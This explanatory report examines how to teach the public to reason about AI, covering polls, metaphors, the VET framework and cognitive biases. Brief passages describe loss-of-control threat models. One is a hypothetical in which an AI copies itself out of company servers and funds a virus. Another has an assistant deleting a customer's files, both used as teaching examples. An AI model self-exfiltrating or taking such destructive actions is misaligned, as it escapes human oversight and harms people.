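# Helping the public reason about AI: simple models, metaphors and arguments, and how to test them

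## The idea of raising general reasoning, and its application to AI

The "sanity waterline" is the general level of reasoning in a population. Raising it removes many separate errors at once, including errors that nobody argued against individually. The phrase comes from a 2009 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about AI and human reasoning. Some people concerned with AI have since applied the idea more narrowly. They want to give the public simple explanations, comparisons and arguments that spread easily and correct common errors about AI's direction and risks. Their subject is the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do much of the work, research and decision-making that people do now.

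### The 2009 post

In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, Yudkowsky (2009) assumed that religion is an error and used it as his example. He argued that if religion vanished overnight, the failures of reasoning that had made room for it would remain. He compared it to a dead canary in a coal mine, because throwing out the bird doesn't remove the gas.

He then asked what a teacher should teach if they hope students will lose their religion but may not mention religion, hint at it or use any example connected with it. Five years later, researchers would survey the students and compare them with a control group. Any direct attack on religion would invalidate the experiment.

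Yudkowsky's answer was a list of general skills. Students would learn to ask what a belief predicts, weigh evidence by the rules of probability and resist pressure to conform. They would also learn to notice "curiosity-stoppers", answers that end an inquiry without explaining anything. His historical example was vitalism, the old theory that a special life force animates living things. He thought one undergraduate course with no prerequisites could briefly introduce nearly all of this. Yet he observed that some Nobel laureates are religious and that their colleagues do not take them aside to correct them, though they surely would if a laureate argued that Santa Claus exists. He concluded that the waterline was very low even at the top of science.

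Because the design bans any mention of religion, students can't simply repeat what the teacher wants to hear. They have to apply the skill to religion unaided.

But Yudkowsky reported no trial, and the design assumes that people are religious because they reason badly. In the 2013 re-run of *Raising the Sanity Waterline* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that religion also brings company and support, which a good reasoner might want to keep. Another doubted that anyone could measure the waterline. Researchers could count horoscopes in the press or track spending on homeopathy, but people would replace those errors with new ones, so these measures would go out of date.

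There is little evidence of success since then. *Book Review: How Minds Change* (2023), written by a LessWrong member, judged that the project had built a thriving community but failed nearly everywhere outside it. The review argued that the writing attracted people who were already curious and clever (forum surveys gave an average IQ of 138) and left everyone else behind. This is one member's impression, without any measurement of the wider public, but the same selection effect can mislead anyone who judges a message by the people who chose to read it. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* flatly rejects the promise, which it finds implicit in Yudkowsky's writings, that an art of thinking will solve all of a person's problems. The skills are also hard to teach. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: The Scout Mindset* says that telling people to avoid a bias does not work, even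 with good explanations and many examples.

### What changes when the subject is AI

Part of the method also works for AI. A teacher can explain repeated doubling with bank interest, or use horoscopes to show why a claim should predict something, without mentioning AI. But success has to be measured differently. Yudkowsky could count lost religion as success because he took the right answer as known. Nobody knows whether people will keep control of advanced AI, so a teacher who counts how many people come to agree with them is measuring persuasion. A fairer measure is discernment, the ability to accept true claims and reject false ones, whichever side they support.

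General reasoning skill also reaches its limits sooner with AI, because someone can reason well about evidence and still know nothing about how AI systems work or how fast they have improved. Any useful lesson must at some point discuss AI, and the teacher can then convey their own opinion without meaning to.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, faced this problem publicly when it made AI safety its focus. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon (2016) made students several promises on its behalf. Staff would include all the information a student would want, even where they thought it might lead the student to a wrong conclusion. They would introduce students to skilled thinkers of any view. And they would use no method that would work less well if students understood it. That last promise is also a good test for public messages,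 because it rules out slogans that work only on people who do not see how they work.

A donor replied in the comments that candour was not enough, because staff surrounded by people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that support the worry. The donor added that laypeople can't check whether AI risk has gone down, whereas they can look up the global average temperature to see whether work on climate is succeeding. Neither side had data, but the donor's argument seems stronger, since a teacher can be open about holding a view and still choose slanted examples without noticing. One remedy is to teach skills in pairs that support opposite conclusions, so that a lesson on how doubling surprises people comes with a lesson on how bottlenecks slow things down.

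### Models, metaphors, arguments and biases

A public-facing model is a simplified account of how something works, designed to let non-specialists draw correct conclusions. For example, *VET* (Morris, 2026) explains why people misapply AI tools using the idea that AI has a jagged profile of abilities, with strengths and weaknesses in different places from a person's. A reader who holds this model will not assume that a system that writes an excellent essay can also be relied on for medical advice.

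A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and only some of the conclusions people draw from it are true. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. The phrase is a useful reminder that fluent text doesn't prove understanding. But it can also suggest that a language model can only repeat what it has heard, which fits badly with the new solutions to long-standing mathematical problems that Morris cites. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* records a "dazzling range" of such comparisons, which people use both to explain AI and to influence its regulation.

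An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, so a reader who dislikes the conclusion can look for which reason to reject. For example, one argument is that AI progress may speed up because AI systems now help to build the next ones, and better systems will help more. A sceptic can answer that the work is held back by something AI does not help with, such as getting enough chips.

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, measured against a standard of correctness. If a quantity doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years and ends up 64 times as large, so we can prove by arithmetic that people who consistently guess far lower are biased. We have no such proof that someone is biased for thinking AI very unlikely, or very likely, to cause a catastrophe. Davies and Roy-Stang examine how biases could affect the public's view of AI, starting from the concern that errors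 of judgement undermine work on AI safety. That is a fair reason to study the errors, but communicators who start from the same concern have to avoid treating every low estimate of danger as a bias.

### Accuracy and mobilisation

Public communication about AI can aim to make people's beliefs more accurate, or to make people more worried or more active, which this report calls mobilisation. Defenders of mobilisation argue that a well-funded industry will get the AI policy it wants unless voters care, and that past movements changed policy by raising an issue's salience, meaning how high it ranks among the problems people think important. Those who put accuracy first can reply that a mobilised public may demand the wrong policies if it misunderstands AI.

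A message can move people to act while misleading them. In 2023 many scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Morris reports that some of them may have wanted only to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, possibly over a very long period, while headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. Those headlines gave readers more reason to act but a false idea of what the signatories believed. Conversely, someone who learns from a careful report that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance of disaster at 10%, 20% and even 50% in different interviews, and that other researchers reject such figures, is better informed but may well do less. Reassurance can fail too, since telling frightened people that "it's only autocomplete" will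 calm them but leave them unprepared.

Statisticians have written rules for communicators who choose accuracy. In the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Don't ask for trust in statistics, earn it*, David Spiegelhalter restates some of them, including to "inform and not persuade", to offer balance but not false balance, and to be open about uncertainty. According to The Communication Initiative's *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence*, Cambridge researchers found that balance and admitted uncertainty did not substantively reduce a message's trustworthiness compared with a more persuasive version. A campaigner would still want to know whether the balanced version moves anyone to act, which trust does not measure.

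### The main positions on AI risk

People who fear loss of control base their argument on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such a system would develop its own goals, could defeat humans to achieve them and would be too complex for humans to control, so building it would lead to extinction. This is the central example of an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. According to AlgorithmWatch, a critic of this position, its holders conclude that the danger dwarfs every other problem and that people must prevent it in advance because nobody could beat such a system afterwards. Whether AI could escape control at all is still disputed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the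 subject and found a fragmented debate full of bold claims, many of them unsubstantiated. Their finding is a reason to distrust confident versions of the argument, but it is not evidence that humans will keep control.

People who worry about misuse fear that AI will obey people who want to do harm. Criminals or hostile states could use powerful systems to design weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. A related fear is that a small group might use AI to take control and keep it. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, but AI systems could do that work instead.

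Some critics think that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. They point to biased systems in policing, hiring and social services, and to workers replaced by software that does their jobs worse. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the term "artificial intelligence" itself misleads consumers. AlgorithmWatch cites the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research as a sign of how the extinction scenario affects where resources go.

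The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fourth position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and personal computers did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. As evidence, they list about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as reoffend or mistreat a child. Most of these use simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

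Amdahl's law supports this expectation. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a process by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including two to find a candidate molecule. Even if AI makes the search instant, trials and approval still take eight years, so the whole process is only 1.25 times as fast. The argument is weaker where few slow stages remain. Programming looks like such a case, since Morris reports that some technology companies now require staff to use AI coding tools and that hiring of junior programmers has slowed.

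### Sorting what people say: the VET framework

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, built the VET framework to help the public judge what they read about AI. VET stands for valence (how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is), effectiveness (how well the speaker thinks it works) and trajectory (how fast the speaker expects change). Trajectory covers technical progress, adoption and effects on society, and a speaker may expect a different speed for each. Morris uses these dimensions to describe four common US narratives about AI.

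| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples that Morris gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares, Hinton |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna, Gary Marcus |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor, Rodney Brooks |

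She finds exaggeration in all four views. She cites self-driving cars as evidence against hype, since they spread far more slowly than their makers predicted, even after the technology worked. She thinks doom leads people to overestimate the chance of very unlikely events, and also to overtrust AI, because it presents the systems as so capable. She argues that people in denial expect AI to be perfect, when the fair comparison is with human doctors or officials, who also make mistakes. Normalcy is the mildest of the four, but she thinks it could still leave people unprepared for the speed of change.

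The framework works better for sorting claims than for scoring them. "Doom" and "denial" are a critic's labels, and few of the people she lists would accept them. The framework puts loss of control and misuse in the same category, although they call for different remedies. A hiring tool that works badly does harm when employers adopt it, so a person can consistently say both that AI does not work and that its rapid adoption will do harm, though Morris sees a conflict between the two. Calling extinction an extremely low-probability event assumes an answer to the question in dispute, and Hinton's figures contradict that answer. Readers can safely take from VET the habit of asking for separate evidence on each dimension. For example, "AI will cure every disease within five years" contains a claim about ability and a claim about speed, and good evidence for the first does not support the second.

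The table also shows that hype and doom differ only in valence. This is how Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, could write essays that Morris counts as hype and also sign the 2023 statement on extinction. By 2026 the public urgently needed a way to judge this double message, because Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model that could find large numbers of critical security flaws, and leading companies were openly using AI to speed up AI research. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that critics saw hypocrisy or marketing in warnings from firms that were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster. The warnings were often about unreleased models, which the public would not see for weeks.

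## Finding out what people already believe about AI

Before correcting an error, a communicator needs to know how many people make it. Polls count opinions cheaply, so they come first. But polls rarely show why people hold an opinion, or what they pictured when they heard "AI". To learn this, researchers have to let people answer in their own words, collect the comparisons people use, or interview them at length.

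### What polls found in 2026

Americans are more worried about AI than they were five years ago, but most of the increase happened in less than a year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% in August 2023, and has barely changed since.

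Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 42% to 55% among US adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Across all ages, 71% now think AI will mean fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares surveys from 17 countries and finds that since 2022 people have used AI more, trusted it less and worried about it more.

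All these people were answering a pollster who had just brought up AI. Gallup (2026) instead asks Americans an open question about what they think is the most important problem facing the country. In July, 28% of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", and that category didn't pass 1% in any month from January to July. The category may miss some worry about AI, since someone who fears losing their job to AI might answer "jobs", but only 1% named unemployment or jobs.

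Concern about AI is widespread, but as of July people ranked it low among important issues. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios. The summer polls were taken too early to show whether it changed AI's ranking.

A list of issues gives a very different result from an open question. According to GZERO Media (2026), the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. The time frame also differs, since Gallup asks about today. Gallup's figure is more useful to a campaigner who wants to know whether AI will decide anyone's vote this year.

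### How wording produces a majority

When Pew asked Americans how they feel about AI, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. A headline could accurately say that 89% are at least as concerned as excited, or that 46% are at least as excited as concerned. The first suggests a near-consensus against AI and the second suggests a divided country, because each adds the 37% to a different group.

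Leaving out people who expect equal good and harm, or who aren't sure, can turn a minority view into a majority one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of US adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years, 16% expect a positive effect, 31% expect equal good and harm, and 13% are not sure. Counting only those who expect a negative or positive effect raises the negative share from 40% to 71%.

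Mixed feelings about AI are common. In Ipsos surveys across 32 countries, about as many people say they are excited about AI as say they are nervous about it, and often they are the same people. A question that makes them choose between the two will miss one of those feelings.

People also need a way to say that they don't know. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 33% of respondents said they were not sure whether the US or China was more advanced in developing AI. Without a "not sure" option, many of them would have guessed, and their guesses would have looked like opinions.

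Changes in a question's wording can also distort comparisons over time. The question list from Pew Research Center (2026) shows that in 2021 interviewers first explained that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, but later dropped the explanation. The share of concerned people was 37% with the explanation and 38% a year later without it, so the new wording can't account for the later jump to 52%. A pollster could measure the effect of wording properly by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

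### The Seismic survey and its twenty groups

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, ran one of the larger international surveys, polling about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that people put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when they ranked problems unprompted. But when asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about human relationships. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

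That last figure should be quoted with the exact survey question. In its press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation describes a question about whether AI makes people hopeful about the future. About a third were hopeful, a third fearful and a third in between. Someone can believe that AI will benefit humanity in the long run and still not feel hopeful. "Only 31% are confident" also sounds much worse for AI than "people are evenly split", though both seem to refer to the same result.

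Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as one of many things that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. This would explain why AI ranks low as a concern on its own but worries people once it is connected to jobs or family. A Swedish follow-up fits this reading. Futurion (2026), a think tank that worked with Seismic, found that Swedes considered war, terrorism and crime the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make them worse. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help.

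Seismic also sorted its respondents into twenty groups. Each person answered fifteen questions by marking a scale between two opposed statements. Answers to some questions tended to go together. For example, people who feared for their jobs might also distrust AI companies. The analysts merged overlapping questions into a few broad dimensions, so that a subject with five similar questions would not count five times. Each respondent then had a position on these dimensions, like a point on a map.

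The analysts then used a statistical model to find groups of closely spaced points and calculate how likely each person was to belong to each group. They chose twenty groups using a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra complexity, and put each person in their most likely group.

This is a sensible way to find patterns nobody thought to look for, but the groups aren't necessarily communities whose members would recognise each other. Opinions may change gradually from one group to the next, even though the last step draws a sharp border between them. The groups also depend on which fifteen questions were asked.

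Seismic picked out five groups that combined worry about AI with a readiness to take civic action. Members of one, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", are keen users of AI but are twice as likely as the average respondent to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. Choosing groups this way suits mobilisation, which Seismic pursued by later testing campaign messages. A communicator who cares about accuracy would want to find the groups with the most mistaken beliefs, which questions about attitudes can't identify.

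### Answers in people's own words

People who give the same answer in a poll about AI may be thinking of different technologies. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 3% named search engines. In the same survey, 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, but some of them were probably thinking of ChatGPT and others of AI in films.

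People's ratings of their own knowledge are an unreliable measure of what they know about AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. They may well have learned something in those two years, but the figure would also rise if they had only become more confident.

Open questions are most useful for finding out why people disagree. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to a new sample, of whom 31% disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed:

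| Reason | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Only two people objected that AI has no body, so a campaigner who had prepared a careful answer to it would have wasted the effort.

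The most common reason for disagreeing, that other problems mattered more, was partly a response to the statement's wording. The statement ranked AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, so people could reject the comparison and still want governments to reduce the risk from AI. Younger people were much more likely than older people to give this reason (43% against 28%), and many of those answers concerned climate change.

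These figures are dated, because "not yet" was a judgement about the AI of the time, and the same people might answer differently today. People also invent reasons for opinions they already hold, so answering someone's stated objection may not change their mind.

### Metaphors that the public supplies

Many people can't describe how AI works but can say what it is like. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through the online platform Prolific, over twelve months of data collection between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had people complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They removed answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, which left 11,790 metaphors.

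Software grouped the metaphors by similarity of meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into twenty types. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

The researchers also wanted to know how human-like people considered AI, without asking them directly. They had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. By this measure, human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. Teachers, friends and assistants became more common as metaphors, while computers and search engines became less common. Metaphors also became 41% warmer but suggested 8% less competence.

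The types are useful to a communicator because each leads to a different mistake. Someone who thinks of AI as a search engine expects it to look up its answers, so they won't be on guard when it invents a source. Someone who thinks of it as a friend may assume it has their interests at heart.

The percentages are less reliable. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI *works*, so a person who resented AI could still have answered "a calculator", and we can't infer much from the 57 "thief" metaphors about how many people feel robbed. The scoring is also sometimes wrong, since the published examples of warm metaphors include "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief".

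The researchers found that people's metaphors for AI helped predict their trust in it and willingness to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the passage of time explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%, which still left most of the variation unexplained. These results don't show that a new metaphor would change anyone's trust, since people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

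Public metaphors for AI have probably changed since August 2024, though good evidence is scarce. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), a post on the blog Making Science Public, describes a shift from metaphors of wonder, such as oracles and wizards, to critical ones, such as funhouse mirrors and snake oil. But the blog's 2024 list came from public discussion and its 2025 list mainly from academic papers, so some of the shift may be due to academics being more critical.

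### Everyday products and unreleased systems

Much of what people believe about AI comes from the products they have tried. Axios illustrated this in September 2026 with two typical people. A mid-career manager uses AI to search and to write better emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't understand the hype. An Anthropic data scientist watches rapidly improving models all day and thinks the danger to civilisation is obvious. Staff at AI laboratories also use unreleased models and see early training data on future ones months ahead.

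These are journalists' sketches, but the survey by Gottfried and colleagues suggests that many people are like the manager. In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, and 24% used them daily. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42%.

"A more clever Google search" is a fair description of what the manager has seen. He or she lacks information about other systems and how quickly they change, and a lesson in logic would not supply it. The data scientist's view has a weakness too, because Axios describes him or her as also spending nights and weekends talking to people with the same obsession. Outsiders can't check claims about a model that only people inside the company have used.

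It therefore helps to ask people which AI product they last used, when, and for what. A communicator can then start from that experience, show what a current public system does with the same task, and say which further claims depend on what a company has said.

### From a gap to a lesson

M. Granger Morgan and his colleagues, who study how to communicate risk, developed a method for planning what to teach people based on what they already believe. They use "mental model" to mean a person's own picture of how a danger arises and what could prevent it. Their method depends on comparing these pictures with an expert account. Cheng and colleagues use the same term for what metaphors reveal, but they did not make that comparison.

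Researchers begin by having experts draw a diagram of causes, with arrows leading from the first decisions to the possible harm. Then they interview laypeople. The interviewer starts with an open prompt such as "Tell me about AI" and follows up on whatever the person mentions, to avoid suggesting ideas. The researchers compare each interview with the diagram and mark which links are missing, wrong or too vague to use. They then give a questionnaire to a larger sample to find out how common each gap is. The message focuses on gaps that would lead people to a wrong conclusion or a bad decision, and leaves out the rest of what experts know.

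Suppose the danger is an AI assistant that deletes a customer's files. A simple expert diagram might run like this:

developers train a model on examples → it acquires behaviour that nobody wrote → testers catch some faults but not all → a customer gives it access to files → it deletes the wrong ones

Suppose a layperson says that AI can't do anything it isn't programmed to do, as some people told Rethink Priorities. Their diagram has only two steps: a programmer writes the rules, and the AI follows them. It leaves out training, which a short lesson can add: "Engineers don't write out a chatbot's behaviour rule by rule. They train it on examples and then test what it does, and tests can miss things." To check whether the lesson worked, the researcher could ask whether engineers can always fix a harmful answer by finding and deleting the faulty line of code. Someone who has only memorised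 the word "training" may still say yes.

The same diagram can correct needless alarm. Someone who thinks of *The Terminator* may expect AI to become dangerous when it "wakes up", while someone else feels safe because a machine has no feelings. Both think the danger depends on consciousness, which is not in the diagram. They would learn more from asking what the system can do, what it has access to and who checks its work.

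The method is harder to use for loss of control because experts would not all draw the same diagram. Some would include an arrow from very capable AI to AI that escapes human control, and others would reject it. A fair version would mark that arrow as disputed and teach people why experts disagree about it. If the diagram followed only one group of experts, researchers would count every layperson who agreed with the other group as having a gap in their knowledge.

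## Choosing which errors of judgement to correct

A person can know all the facts in an expert's diagram and still judge them badly, for example by thinking a detailed story is more likely than a vague one. According to Davies and Roy-Stang, psychologists have described more than 200 biases, some of which are the same bias under different names. Nobody can teach the public all of them, and a communicator who teaches only the biases that make people too calm about AI, or only those that make them too frightened, has taken a side.

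### Three lists of biases

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists errors that could affect how people think about disasters as large as human extinction. Yudkowsky took them from experiments on everyday judgement because, he said, there was no experimental work yet on extinction itself.

By 2018 many well-known experiments in psychology had failed when other researchers repeated them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch therefore drafted a shorter list, limited to effects that he thought had held up:

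- **Illusion of control:** expecting more success from your own actions than the odds justify.
- **Scope insensitivity:** reacting in much the same way to a thousand deaths as to a million.
- **Escalation of commitment:** putting more effort into a failing project because you have already put in so much.
- **Mere exposure:** liking something more as it becomes familiar.
- **Optimism bias:** thinking you are less likely than your peers to get cancer, divorce or have a car accident.

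Critch cited reviews of 53 experiments on the illusion of control and 208 on mere exposure. But he was writing about developers who misjudge a system they have built. Most people have no failing AI project to defend, so parts of his list of errors don't apply to them.

Davies and Roy-Stang describe about twenty biases and suggest remedies for most of them. They explain how each bias could distort opinions about AI, often in both directions, and propose experiments to test this. Their claims about AI are therefore mostly predictions from research on other subjects.

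Predictions of this kind can fail. Commentators often worried that warnings about AI wiping out humanity would distract people from the harm it already does. The University of Zurich reports that when Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this, people stayed aware of present harms even after seeing such warnings.

### A rule for choosing

A communicator should correct an error only if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the dispute about AI. This rules out correcting people for optimism or pessimism about extinction, because nobody knows the real risk.

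"Normalcy bias", the tendency to expect life to go on as usual despite warnings, is also a poor choice. PauseAI's campaign page *The difficult psychology of existential risk* cites office workers who stopped to shut down their computers during the attacks of 11 September 2001, and claims that the same bias is now at work with AI. We know those workers were wrong to wait because the towers fell, but nobody knows whether people who carry on as usual despite warnings about AI are making the same mistake.

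Researchers can check people's answers against arithmetic, the rules of probability and events that have already happened. They can also check whether the answers are consistent with each other, which works even for questions about the distant future. Yudkowsky describes an experiment with professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave significantly higher figures, which was an error whatever happened in 1983, because two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone.

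Davies and Roy-Stang propose a similar test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI with broader abilities than the average person in nearly all fields. Researchers would ask some people how likely it is that a particular company will create AGI this century, and others how likely it is that anyone will. If the first group gave higher estimates, people would be making a mistake, whatever the true chance of AGI.

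A drawback of the rule is that it leaves out how dangerous AI is, the question that matters most to many people. A communicator can still discuss that question, but as an argument that readers may reject.

### Detailed stories

The analysts' mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment, 88 students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and ranked statements about her by probability. Yudkowsky reports that 89% thought "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". This is an error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Davies and Roy-Stang cite a later replication in which 58.1% made the same mistake.

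Suppose a campaigner tells this story about AI: a system copies itself out of a company's computers, earns money online and pays a laboratory to make a virus, which kills millions. Give the first step a 50% chance. If it happens, give the second step 60%. If both happen, give the third 30%, and if all three happen, give the last 20%. The chance of the whole story is then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018, or just under 2%.

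These figures are invented, but whatever figures we use, the whole story can't be likelier than its least likely step. A listener who finds each step believable may still think the whole story quite likely.

The sum can also make the risk look too small. The 2% applies only to this story, and AI could kill millions in other ways, so the total chance is at least 2% and may be much higher. A listener who had never thought of this route would also be right to raise their estimate a little on hearing it. A sceptic can make almost any danger look tiny by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a low probability.

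People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment in which participants chose between two bets. The first was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. The second was on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Participants consistently chose the first bet, although it was slightly worse.

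A detailed reassurance can mislead in the same way as a detailed warning. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one would be fatal. If each safeguard has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

### Guesses, numbers and feelings

Overconfidence is the easiest bias to check, because researchers can compare people's confidence with the facts. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people gave ranges for quantities such as total US egg production, and were supposed to be 98% sure that each range contained the true figure. Out of 1,000 ranges, about 20 should have missed, but 426 did. A review of 34 experiments also found strong overconfidence. Experts can be overconfident too. When seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath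 it gave way, none of their ranges contained the true height, though each was meant to have a 50% chance of doing so.

Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. He had once said there was a 90% chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By 2008 he was calling this "complete gibberish" and wondering where he had got the numbers.

Anchoring means relying too much on the first number you hear. In the classic study, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after the lower number and 45% after the higher one. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring, though Davies and Roy-Stang cite a later experiment on forecasts in which it did.

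They suggest that asking whether AGI will arrive before 2050 could pull people's own estimates towards 2050. Researchers could test this by randomly splitting a sample in two and asking each half about a different date. But someone who changes their mind after hearing a well-informed expert's estimate may be learning from it rather than being misled.

Scope neglect, which Critch calls "scope insensitivity", is harder to classify as an error, because no formula gives the correct amount to pay to save, say, a bird. The study results still look absurd. In one study, people would pay on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, people would pay only four times as much to avoid a risk of death from chlorinated drinking water when the risk was 600 times as high.

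PauseAI argues that a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people is as important as the certain death of 80 million. The multiplication is right, but it doesn't prove that people must care about the two equally, and philosophers disagree about whether they must. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) reports that small changes in wording also affect how bad people think extinction would be. A teacher can therefore help people understand the size of a number, but should leave them to decide how much it matters.

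Feelings about a technology can also affect beliefs about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people who learned that a technology such as nuclear power was riskier also came to think it less beneficial, despite learning nothing about its benefits. He thinks the heuristic once affected his own view of AI. He expected more good from it than from any other technology, and for a time he felt no anxiety about it.

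Most of these biases could push opinions about AI either way. The examples in this table are predictions:

| Bias | How it could exaggerate danger | How it could hide danger |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | A detailed disaster story seems too likely | A detailed safety plan seems too reliable |
| Overconfidence | Certainty that disaster will come | Certainty that it will not |
| Anchoring | One scientist's high figure pulls up other estimates | A distant date makes powerful AI seem far off |
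| Affect heuristic | Dislike of AI makes every risk seem larger | Enthusiasm for AI makes every risk seem smaller |

### Errors that can exaggerate the danger

The availability heuristic means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Americans in a 1978 study thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Yudkowsky also cites a follow-up which found that people's errors were closely related to the number of reports in two newspapers.

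News about AI could have the same effect, though Davies and Roy-Stang note that repeated company advertising could make AI seem safer than it is. A lack of examples misleads people too. Nobody remembers a human extinction, and people who have lived only through small floods tend not to prepare for larger ones.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using this heuristic. They discuss Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with an AI chatbot. They acknowledge that people may think such deaths are more common than they are, but argue that vivid stories of present harm can make AI more salient "regardless of how common they may be". Such stories may well mobilise people while making their beliefs less accurate. A communicator who cares about accuracy could tell the same story and say how many such cases are known, or admit that there is no reliable count.

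People also attribute human motives to machines. PauseAI observes that fiction often shows AI as evil or longing to be human, which can make people fear a machine that hates them. The same habit can reassure people if it leads them to expect a very intelligent system to be wise and kind. Both conclusions depend on assuming that a machine that writes like a person must also have human feelings.

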